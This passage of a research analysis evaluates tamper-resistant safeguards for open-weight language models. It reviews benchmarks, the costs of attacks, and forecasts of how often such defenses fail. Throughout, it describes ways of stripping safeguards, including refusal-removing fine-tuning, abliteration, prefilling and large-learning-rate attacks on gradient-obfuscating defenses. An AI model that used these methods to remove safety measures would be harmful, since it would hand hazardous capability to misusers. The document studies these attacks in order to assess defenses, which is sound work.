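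Both counts also leave out attacks that need no training, such as the abliteration that Kuo and colleagues used on SEAM and TAR. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues more generally that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal signals with much less effort.

#### Harm at a fixed loss of ability

*TamperBench* limits the loss of ability to a tenth of a model's MMLU-Pro score. Without that limit, the search for the most harmful settings cut Qwen3-8B's score from 59% to 18%. The resulting model complied with requests but was probably little help.

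Limiting the loss in score to a tenth matters, because allowing a loss of a fifth made several models look more harmful. The limit is also relative to the defended model's score before the attack. TAR's model started at 18%, so an attacker had to preserve only about 16%. The measure takes the best of 40 trials without counting what they cost.

#### The tamper resistance integral

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, combined the whole course of an attack into one number. They fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps and tested them every 100 steps. Safety is the share of hazardous-biology questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average score on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral (TRI) adds up their product over the attack:

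$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot\text{Capability}(t)\,dt$$

The published scores are all below 1, so they appear to be averages over the 500 steps.

Suppose two models both score 70% on the general tests and both end the attack at 60% on hazardous biology. The first scored 60% from the start, so its TRI is 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.28. The second stayed at 25% for 400 steps before rising, and its TRI is about 0.48. A test run only at the end of the attack would not show this difference.

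But a model can also score high on TRI because it never had much knowledge of hazardous biology. The two highest scores went to Phi-3-Mini (0.358) and Qwen3-1.7B (0.334), small models with no added tamper defense. The best defended Llama model, which was trained with perturbed internal signals, scored 0.321, compared with 0.316 for an undefended Llama 3.1. Dahlgren and Muhamed used only 100 questions per test, which gives each accuracy a standard error of up to 5 points, so that difference is weak evidence that the defense helped.

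TAR came last, mainly because its capability averaged only 0.144. Its safety score of 0.917 means it answered about 8% of the biology questions correctly, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model was probably failing to give usable answers. The 500-step window is another weakness, because a safeguard that collapses at step 501 scores the same as one that never collapses.

### What a twentyfold gain costs

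*DETER*'s largest model needed 20 times as much retraining as one protected by document filtering alone. Converting that into computation shows how small the absolute cost is. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, two to compute the output and four to compute the gradients. For 1.03 billion parameters and 2.09 million tokens, that gives

$$6 \times (1.03\times10^{9}) \times (2.09\times10^{6}) \approx 1.3\times10^{16}$$

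A graphics processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible rate for a data-center chip, would finish in about 32 seconds, which costs about 3 cents at $3 an hour. An attacker who tried 40 settings would spend about a dollar. Undoing document filtering alone would take about 1.5 seconds. *DETER* acknowledges that these budgets are small in absolute terms.

The table shows how the cost changes with size, using *DETER*'s token counts and its ratio of about 20 pretraining tokens per parameter.

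| Parameters | Gain over filtering | Operations to undo | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 3× | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 0.017% |
| 224 million | 4× | 6.3 × 10¹⁴ | 0.010% |
| 521 million | 14× | 4.9 × 10¹⁵ | 0.015% |
| 1.03 billion | 20× | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 0.010% |

The largest model is 9 times the size of the smallest, and takes about 49 times as much computation to retrain and about 83 times as much to pretrain. So the computation needed to undo the safeguard grows with model size, but more slowly than the computation needed for pretraining.

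If the share stayed at 0.01%, a model with 100 billion parameters would need about 200 million tokens of retraining, which would take 83 hours on one such processor and cost about $250. That model would be a hundred times larger than the largest one tested, and *DETER* cautions that its trends may not extend to bigger models or to genuinely hazardous subjects. The largest model tested also used a weaker suppression setting than the others, so the trend doesn't isolate the effect of model size.

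Stating an attack's cost as a share of pretraining cost can also make the attack look easier than it is. If a model cost $100 million to train, 0.01% is $10,000, enough to deter a hobbyist. Besides computation, the attacker needs enough skill to run the training and suitable data, which is free for PubMed but may be hard to find for a dangerous subject.

### The case for raising the cost

Qi and colleagues distinguish worst-case security from average-case safety, which concerns ordinary users who accidentally remove a safeguard while fine-tuning for an innocent purpose. They regard protection against such accidents as real progress. They also accept that raising adversaries' average costs could make a defense valuable even if it does nothing in the worst case.

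Some evidence suggests that defenses can hold off a weaker attacker. A tuned variant of TAR cut the harmfulness score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22 under *TamperBench*'s reduced attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data.

Delaying misuse could also be valuable. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues call for more investment in making society resilient to biological and other threats. A safeguard that delayed misuse for a year would give that work an extra year. Recovery times of 32 seconds or even 83 hours are too short to do this. The delay would have to come from the time attackers need to find a working method, and it would end when someone published that method.

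### One person pays, and everyone downloads

The main objection is that only one person has to pay to remove the safeguard. If removal costs $10,000 and 5,000 people download the altered model, the cost is $2 per person. Someone who could not have fine-tuned the model at any price can download the altered copy, which undermines the argument about casual misuse.

Casper and colleagues give evidence that people share altered models. Developers have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and modified image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Wallace and colleagues also point to public "uncensored" versions of existing models.

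The objection is probably weaker for specialized dangerous knowledge. A model that never refuses has many harmless uses, so people publish such models. Fewer people would want to publish a model retrained on methods for making pathogens, and an attacker who needs secrecy has to pay the whole cost alone. But a group planning something that serious may also have more money.

### The gpt-oss tests and the best alternative

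Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, Wallace and colleagues at the company tested what a well-funded attacker could do with it. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, strong training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but lacked the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

Extra training that rewarded compliance cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while preserving the model's other abilities. If any successful attack counts as a break, this training broke the refusals before the public had the weights.

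The researchers then trained the model further on biology, with a web browser and specialist data. It scored one point higher than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on one of four internal biology tests and lower on the other three. On outside tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model with browsing. Similar training on hacking contests barely helped. In simulated networks, no model tested completed an attack without hints.

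The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these results and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss-120b's scores.

The second finding depends on the best-alternative criterion, since an attacker who strips the refusals gains little that other open models don't already offer. The comparison may understate the alternatives, because the researchers did not fine-tune the rival models. But the researchers also used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out, so a real attacker might get more from gpt-oss than they did.

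Wallace and colleagues also warn against judging each release only by what it adds. If every new open model scores 4 points above the best one before it, ten releases add 40 points, though no single release looks alarming. They recommend also considering a model's absolute risk.

### The weight-level tally under each criterion

The tally of twelve weight-level defenses counted any fine-tuning as a fair attack. The table below gives two new tallies, one that includes every kind of attack and one that includes only attacks within the limits the designers set or tested.

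| Defense | Any successful attack | Within the designers' limits |
|---|---|---|
| RepNoise, TAR, VAA, SDD | Broken | Broken |
| Booster, Vaccine | Broken | Weakened |
| RSN-Tune | Broken | Unresolved |
| SEAM | Broken | Unresolved |
| CTRAP | Weakened | No break shown |
| Unlearn-Smooth, T-Vaccine, CTRL | Unresolved | Unresolved |

If any attack counts, SEAM is also broken, because abliteration removed nearly all its protection, and the total is eight of the nine defenses with a clear verdict. If only attacks within the designers' limits count, the total is four of seven. Booster and Vaccine kept some protection against weaker attackers, and nobody tested RSN-Tune against the attacker its designers had in mind. CTRAP's share of harmful answers rose by no more than 0.08 under its designers' attack settings, but an adaptive attack with the same amount of data might raise it further.

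Counting only attacks that cost up to $1,000 would probably give the same verdicts as counting attacks of any cost. The largest attack by Qi and colleagues on TAR used 64,000 examples. Even if each example contained 2,048 tokens, training the 8-billion-parameter model on them would take about 4.4 processor-hours and cost around $13. Forty attempts would cost about $520. The other attacks would have to be far larger to exceed $1,000.

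None of the twelve defenses counts as broken by the best-alternative criterion, but none prevents any misuse either. The rechecks used defended copies of models such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and anyone can download the ordinary versions, so an attacker has no reason to start with a defended copy. How hard a defense is to remove matters only if the developer releases no undefended version of the model and no other open model is as capable.

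## Whether the record justifies expecting new weight-level defenses to fail

The record justifies expecting a new weight-level defense to fail if its developers add it to a model that has already learned the dangerous material. A forecaster should put the chance of failure at around 85% when counting only complete breaks, and between 55% and 80% when holding each defense to the limits its designers set. The record provides much less evidence about models that were never trained on the material.

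### Why the older record might transfer

In every recheck, the designers published their defense first, and the attackers then built an attack against it. Releasing a model's weights makes that order permanent and lets the attacker combine methods. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters protected by SEAM, Kuo and colleagues got harmful answers to 20% of requests by prefilling, 41% by abliteration, and 80% by using both together.

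Attackers also have methods they have hardly tried. Casper and colleagues note that pruning a model, merging it with another, and storing its weights at lower precision are known to weaken safety. At the time of their paper, researchers had not yet used these methods to attack tamper-resistant training.

Designers still test their own defenses too narrowly, as they did with earlier defenses. According to Zloczower and colleagues, they usually test against one fine-tuning procedure with a fixed loss, optimizer and data budget. TAR's designers did more than most. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, they varied the optimizer, learning rate, dataset and batch size, and reported that resistance was uneven against some learning rates they had not simulated in training. But nobody had systematically tested these safeguards against abliteration or prefilling before Kuo and colleagues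 tried them, although both attacks were already well known.

The closest parallel is between anchoring defenses and the obfuscated gradients of 2018. Zloczower and colleagues themselves call Booster, VAA, Vaccine and Unlearn-Smooth "gradient-obfuscation defenses". They describe three ways in which anchoring can stall an attacker who wants to reach harmful but useful weights θ*. Let *g* be the gradient of the harmful loss at the released weights, *d* the direction from there to θ*, and θₖ the weights after *k* steps of the attack. An anchoring defense tries to bring about one of these conditions:

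$$\|g\| \approx 0, \qquad g \cdot d \ge 0, \qquad L_h(\theta_k) > \tau_h$$

In the first case, the harmful loss has almost no slope, so training barely changes the weights. In the second, following the slope downhill does not lead toward θ*. In the third, the loss is still above the attacker's threshold after *k* steps. None of these conditions removes θ*, just as rounding an image's brightness values did not remove the adversarial examples near it.

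A model with one weight shows how an attacker can get past the first obstacle. Suppose the weight starts at 0 and the model becomes harmful at 1.5. The loss falls with a slope of only 0.01 between 0 and 0.5, and with a slope of 1 after that. With a step size of 0.1, each update on the flat part moves the weight by 0.001, so the attacker needs 500 updates to cross it and 10 more to finish. With a step size of 10, the attacker crosses the flat part in five updates. The attacker then has to reduce the step size to 0.1, because another update at 10 would move the weight far past 1.5, and finishes in 10 more updates, for a total of 15 instead of 510.

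Zloczower and colleagues' second attack starts with a large learning rate to "kick" the weights out of the region the defense controls, then quickly reduces the rate. They report results for this attack only on SDD, a self-destruction defense, so they have not shown that it beats anchoring.

The parallel is also incomplete. Self-destruction defenses don't hide the gradient at all, and three of the six defenses in that study had already failed under their designers' own attack settings, so hidden gradients can't fully explain those failures.

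### Why it might not

An image attacker may change each brightness value by at most ε. This limit makes a lasting defense possible, because adversarial training and randomized smoothing only have to protect a small region around each image. An attacker who holds a model's weights has no such limit, so in this respect the image record understates the risk to weight-level defenses. If enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, as Casper and colleagues argue, then every such defense fails against an attacker with an unlimited budget, and no experiment is needed to show it.

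TAR copies the structure of adversarial training, a good idea that works less well when nothing limits the attacker. When Kuo and colleagues trained their own TAR models, they simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps. A real attacker can run thousands of steps in any direction, so the simulation covers a tiny part of what the defense will face.

Other differences favor the defender. Someone attacking an image classifier needs only an image and a gradient, and can see immediately whether the classifier's label is wrong. Someone attacking a model's weights has to end up with a useful model, and a person who knows no biology can't easily tell whether the restored model's biology answers are correct. Re-evaluations of these defenses mostly avoid this difficulty, because researchers already have training sets and exams with answer keys.

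How much protection this gives depends on what the safeguard suppresses. Training away refusals takes little data and no expertise, since anyone can see whether the model complied, but specialized knowledge is harder to restore. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much the need for training data would hinder attackers, and they estimate that even an attack of thousands of steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

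Having to keep the model useful also constrains the defender. In tests by Che and colleagues, the best tampering attack raised a TAR model's score on hazardous biology to only 36%, compared with 71% for the undefended model. But before the attack, the TAR model had scored 0.12 out of 1 on a test of written answers, compared with 0.78 for the undefended model, so it would have been of little use to ordinary users either.

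The missing limit on weight changes affects whether a capable attacker can succeed, while the need for data and expertise affects how many people are capable. A forecast of whether researchers will break a defense depends mainly on whether a capable attacker can succeed, so these differences leave the expected failure rate at least as high as in the image record. There is little evidence on how many people could break one in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the real-world efficacy of technical measures against the misuse of open-weight models as a key evidence gap.

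### Other reference classes

Besides defenses for image classifiers, four groups of defenses resemble weight-level defenses in some respect and could serve as comparisons. For three of them, there are counts of how many defenses were broken.

#### Machine unlearning

Che and colleagues tested eight methods for making a model forget hazardous biology, and attacked all eight successfully. After the best tampering attack, one model scored 71%, the same as the undefended model. Five others scored between 64% and 67%, RMU scored 57%, and TAR scored 36%. If "broken" means scoring within 10 points of the undefended model, six of the eight methods (75%) broke.

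This group is very similar to weight-level defenses and partly overlaps with them. RepNoise and TAR appear in both, so adding the two counts would include some evidence twice. Che and colleagues also trained nearly all the models themselves. Still, a later review, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), also concludes that unlearning has obscured hazardous knowledge instead of removing it, and notes that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken state-of-the-art methods.

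#### Hidden keys in software

Software obfuscation means rewriting a program so that people who have a copy can't work out its secrets. White-box cryptography is the branch that hides an encryption key inside a program the attacker can read, run and alter. Its designers face much the same problem as a developer who releases weights. Several public contests have tested their work.

The first contest, in 2017, drew 94 entries. *Security Assessment of White-Box Design Submissions of the CHES 2017 CTF Challenge* (Alpirez Bock and Treff, 2020) reports that attackers broke all of them, most within a few hours. None lasted more than 28 days, according to WhibOx (2019), the organizers' account of the second contest.

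At least one entry in the second contest seems to have survived. An entry earned points for as long as it stayed unbroken, and the first person to extract its key received its current score. The winning design reached 3,308 points, but the best attacker finished with 728, the same score as the second-place design, so apparently nobody extracted the winner's key before the deadline. In the 2024 contest, which used programs that produce digital signatures, the two best designs finished with 224.03 and 160.15 points (WhibOx, 2024). The two best attackers had the same scores, which implies that both designs were broken. The scoreboards don't show what share of all entries was broken in either year.

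Contest entries are easier to submit than research papers, and many contestants were anonymous, so some entries may have been weak. Also, a white-box program has to use its key every time it runs, whereas a language model can do most of its ordinary work without any hazardous knowledge. A developer can therefore leave that knowledge out of the model, an option the contestants didn't have with their keys.

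#### New cryptosystems

The best-documented count covers the 69 complete proposals for quantum-resistant encryption and signature systems that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) accepted in 2017. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) checked which had been broken by November 2023. He counted a system as broken only if the smallest version its designers proposed was clearly easier to break than AES-128, a standard cipher, and he treated doubtful cases as unbroken.

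By that strict rule, 33 of the 69 had failed. Attackers broke 21 during the first round of review, which ended in January 2019, and 12 of the remaining 48 afterward. Bernstein also cites an earlier estimate, based on 15 submissions to the competition that produced AES, that about a third of new ciphers are broken within 12 months.

Like the 2018 conference recheck, this sample has the advantage of including every eligible entry, not just ones the attackers chose. But a cryptosystem's user keeps a key that the attacker never receives. Cryptographers also have a long tradition of trying to break one another's systems.

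#### Model watermarks

Model watermarks are hidden marks that let a developer recognize a model or a copy of it. Some sit in the software that generates text, and users can switch them off. Others sit in the weights and, like safeguards, have to survive fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues cite surveys that describe a continuing difficulty in making such marks both robust and hard to notice, but they give no failure rate. Watermarks can't provide a base rate without a count of failures in a defined group.

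| Reference class | Failures | Rate | Does the attacker hold the secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning methods, any successful attack | 8 of 8 | 100% | Yes |
| Unlearning methods, within 10 points of undefended | 6 of 8 | 75% | Yes |
| White-box programs, 2017 | 94 of 94 | 100% | Yes |
| New cryptosystems, all entries | 33 of 69 | 48% | No |
| New cryptosystems that survived the first round | 12 of 48 | 25% | No |

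The failure rates are much higher where the attacker has a complete copy of what the defense hides. Three groups are too few to establish a rule, and they differ in other ways, such as the maturity of the field. But one would expect this pattern. A safeguard added to a model that already has hazardous knowledge belongs with the first two groups.

### A worked forecast

A forecaster can combine the older failures with the weight-level ones in a single formula. Suppose *k₁* of *n₁* older defenses failed and *k₂* of *n₂* weight-level defenses failed. The weight *w* is how much one older case counts relative to one weight-level case, from 0 (ignore it) to 1 (treat them as equals). The estimated chance that the next weight-level defense fails is

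$$\hat{p} = \frac{w k_1 + k_2 + 0.5}{w n_1 + n_2 + 1}$$

Adding the 0.5 and 1 is equivalent to counting half a failure and half a survival before any data. This keeps a perfect record from producing a forecast of exactly 100%.

The headline count for tailored attacks on older defenses is 41 failures out of 44. All nine weight-level defenses with a clear verdict were broken or weakened, counting any kind of attack. With the older counts weighted by *w* = 0.5, the estimate is (20.5 + 9 + 0.5)/(22 + 9 + 1) = 30/32, or 0.94. The table shows how the estimate changes with *w* and with the counts.

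| Older cases | Weight-level cases | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.1 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 of 44, headline count | 9 of 9, broken or weakened by any attack | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 37 of 44, complete breaks | 8 of 9, complete breaks by any attack | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 37 of 44, complete breaks | 4 of 7, complete breaks within the designers' limits | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
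| 6 of 9, the 2018 conference only | 4 of 7, complete breaks within the designers' limits | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 33 of 69, new cryptosystems | 8 of 9, complete breaks by any attack | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 94 of 94, white-box programs | 8 of 9, complete breaks by any attack | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

In the first two rows, *w* hardly changes the estimate because the two records nearly agree. The formula gives a weighted average, and any weighted average of 0.93 and 0.95 is about 0.94. How closely image defenses resemble weight-level defenses matters more when the records disagree, as in the third row, where the estimate rises by 24 points as *w* goes from 0 to 1.

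The definition of "broken" affects the forecast more than *w* does. With the older cases ignored, changing the definition moves the forecast from 0.95 to 0.56. The choice of reference class matters about as much. The forecast is 0.53 with full weight on the cryptosystems and 0.99 with full weight on the white-box contest.

The second row is the most useful for a developer who wants to know whether a safeguard will stop a determined attacker who has the weights, because that attacker won't respect the designers' limits. The third row is fairer to the designers. The cryptosystem row needs the most caution, because someone attacking a cryptosystem doesn't have the secret.

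### Why 0.94 is less certain than it looks

The formula wrongly treats the defenses as independent draws from one population. Researchers chose which defenses to attack, and some never got a clear test. Three of the twelve defenses in the weight-level tally are unresolved, and five more from Zloczower and colleagues' survey have no attack results. If all eight held, 9 of 17 would have failed and the estimate, ignoring older cases, would drop to 0.53. If all eight failed, it would be 0.97. The first outcome seems unlikely, but the formula doesn't account for it.

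A bigger problem is that the defenses share a flaw. Zloczower and colleagues sort the fifteen defenses they survey into four kinds by training objective. One kind keeps the model aligned under small disturbances, another scrambles its internal signals for harmful text, a third penalizes the result of a simulated attack, and the last ties progress on harmful text to damage elsewhere. All four assume an attacker who trains only for harm. If that assumption is wrong, many defenses fail for the same reason, so counting each failure separately overstates the evidence.

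Statisticians have a rough correction for this. If the outcomes of *n* cases have an average correlation of ρ, the cases carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Nobody has measured ρ for these defenses. If it were 0.5, the nine cases would count as 9/5, or 1.8, independent cases. Nine failures in nine independent trials give a 95% interval of 66% to 100% for the underlying failure rate, while two failures in two trials give 16% to 100%. The forecast also falls, to (1.8 + 0.5)/(1.8 + 1), or 0.82. Adding the 44 older cases doesn't fix this, because they also share flaws and attackers.

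Correlation among past failures can also justify more pessimism about a new defense. If it shares the flaw that broke the earlier ones, it is more likely to fail than any of these averages suggest. The averages don't apply to a defense without that flaw, because they come from a different group.

The formula also has no time limit. Of the 33 known failures among the cryptosystems, 12 came after the first round of review. Released weights stay public indefinitely, so the forecast chance that their defenses will fail should be higher than a forecast for the first year alone.

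### What should lower the forecast for one defense

Survival under serious attack is the most direct evidence, and Bayes' rule shows roughly how much it is worth. Suppose a forecaster starts at 85%, and a competent team breaks 80% of the breakable defenses it attacks. If the team fails, the chance that the defense is breakable becomes

$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.2}{0.85 \times 0.2 + 0.15} \approx 0.53$$

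A second failure by an independent team lowers it to about 18%. But if the second team runs the same attacks as the first, its failure adds almost no evidence. The 80% is a guess, and it would be much lower for a team that runs only a standard test.

Among the cryptosystems, for example, the known failure rate fell from 48% to 25% for those that survived the first round of public review, a large improvement but still far from safe. One survivor, SIKE, lasted until the fourth round. A few weeks after NIST advanced it, researchers demonstrated an attack that took about ten minutes on a single processor core.

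The choice of test matters more than the number of tests. Zloczower and colleagues propose their joint attack, which trains for harm and general ability together, as the minimum test, and say that results against an attacker who trains only for harm should be treated as best-case estimates. Even a defense that passes the joint test has met only a low standard, because Kuo and colleagues' attacks on SEAM and TAR needed no training.

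The nine weight-level failures are a poor guide to O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, because filtering works by a different mechanism. Those models had apparently never learned the hazardous material. This reasoning applies only to some subjects, since filtering does little against general tendencies such as toxicity, and Casper and colleagues conclude that it doesn't work for very narrow scientific topics either. They also note that the filtering applied to gpt-oss was ineffective.

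A proof that covered realistic attacks would do the most to lower the forecast probability that a new defense will fail. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls recent work on mathematical security guarantees promising, but says that nobody has demonstrated it on frontier models. The features shared by older defenses that have held up, such as a visible drawback, should lower the forecast less, because several failed defenses had them too.

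Endorsement by an expert body deserves little or no weight. Of the 28 original proposals that NIST chose for its second round, 10 later failed, or 36%. Of the 20 still-unbroken proposals that NIST passed over, two later failed. If the failures had been independent, a random choice would have done this badly less than 1% of the time. Bernstein warns that they weren't independent, because four of the failed systems relied on the same mathematics and fell to the same attack. NIST's choice may also have drawn more attackers to the systems it picked, or NIST may have favored speed over security. Whatever the reason, selection was not a sign of safety, and the same caution applies when a major developer adopts a tamper-resistance method for a release.

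### Whether a locked capability can always be unlocked

A conjecture by Zloczower and colleagues would, if true, settle most forecasts of whether new weight-level defenses will fail. They suggest that if a released model still contains a harmful capability, an adaptive attacker can undo any defense that only blocks access to it. The attacker doesn't need to know how the defense works, only some way to search for nearby weights that keep the model useful and restore the suppressed behavior. They infer that lasting protection may require removing the capability, which they consider too resource-intensive to be practical with current methods.

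None of the nine weight-level defenses with a clear verdict so far is a counterexample. Kuo and colleagues, who used attacks that involve no training, similarly conclude that safeguards remain vulnerable if they suppress answers without removing the knowledge behind them.

The conjecture is hard to test, however, because it doesn't define what a model "contains". One exact standard is the condition for perfect unlearning that Rosati and colleagues use. It requires that no program reading the model's internal representation of a question can predict the answer better than a guess based only on how common each answer is. A model that fails an exam may still not meet this standard, because a program might be able to read the answers from that representation. Finding such a program shows that the knowledge is present, but failing to find one shows little, since there are always more programs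 to try.

The conjecture also can't be falsified unless it sets a limit on the attackers' search. Without one, a broken defense confirms the conjecture, but a surviving defense never counts against it, because the attackers may not have searched long enough. Bernstein makes the same complaint about a model in which every cryptosystem is breakable given enough time. With a limit, a counterexample would be a model whose internal signals demonstrably reveal the hazardous answers but which still withstands every attack within that limit.

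Cryptography shows that locks on information can work in principle. An encrypted file contains its text, and anyone can copy the file, but they can't read the text without the key. An open-weight model, however, has to run on the attacker's machine, so the release must include everything the model needs to run. The white-box contestants faced the same problem, and most of them failed quickly. One entry apparently survived in 2019, but this shows only that one such lock outlasted one contest. A developer might instead encrypt the part of a model that holds a hazardous capability and keep the key. This would work only if that part could be separated from everything else the model does, and the conjecture's supporters could fairly call it a form of removal.

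The proposed remedy, removing the capability, is also less clear-cut than the conjecture suggests. Removal doesn't always take much compute, as O'Brien and colleagues' filter showed, and it isn't always enough. Rosati and colleagues' one-weight model had none of the capability, yet recovered it in a single step. If the conjecture is right, a defense that leaves the capability in place will eventually fail, but developers who remove it still have to show that relearning is slow.
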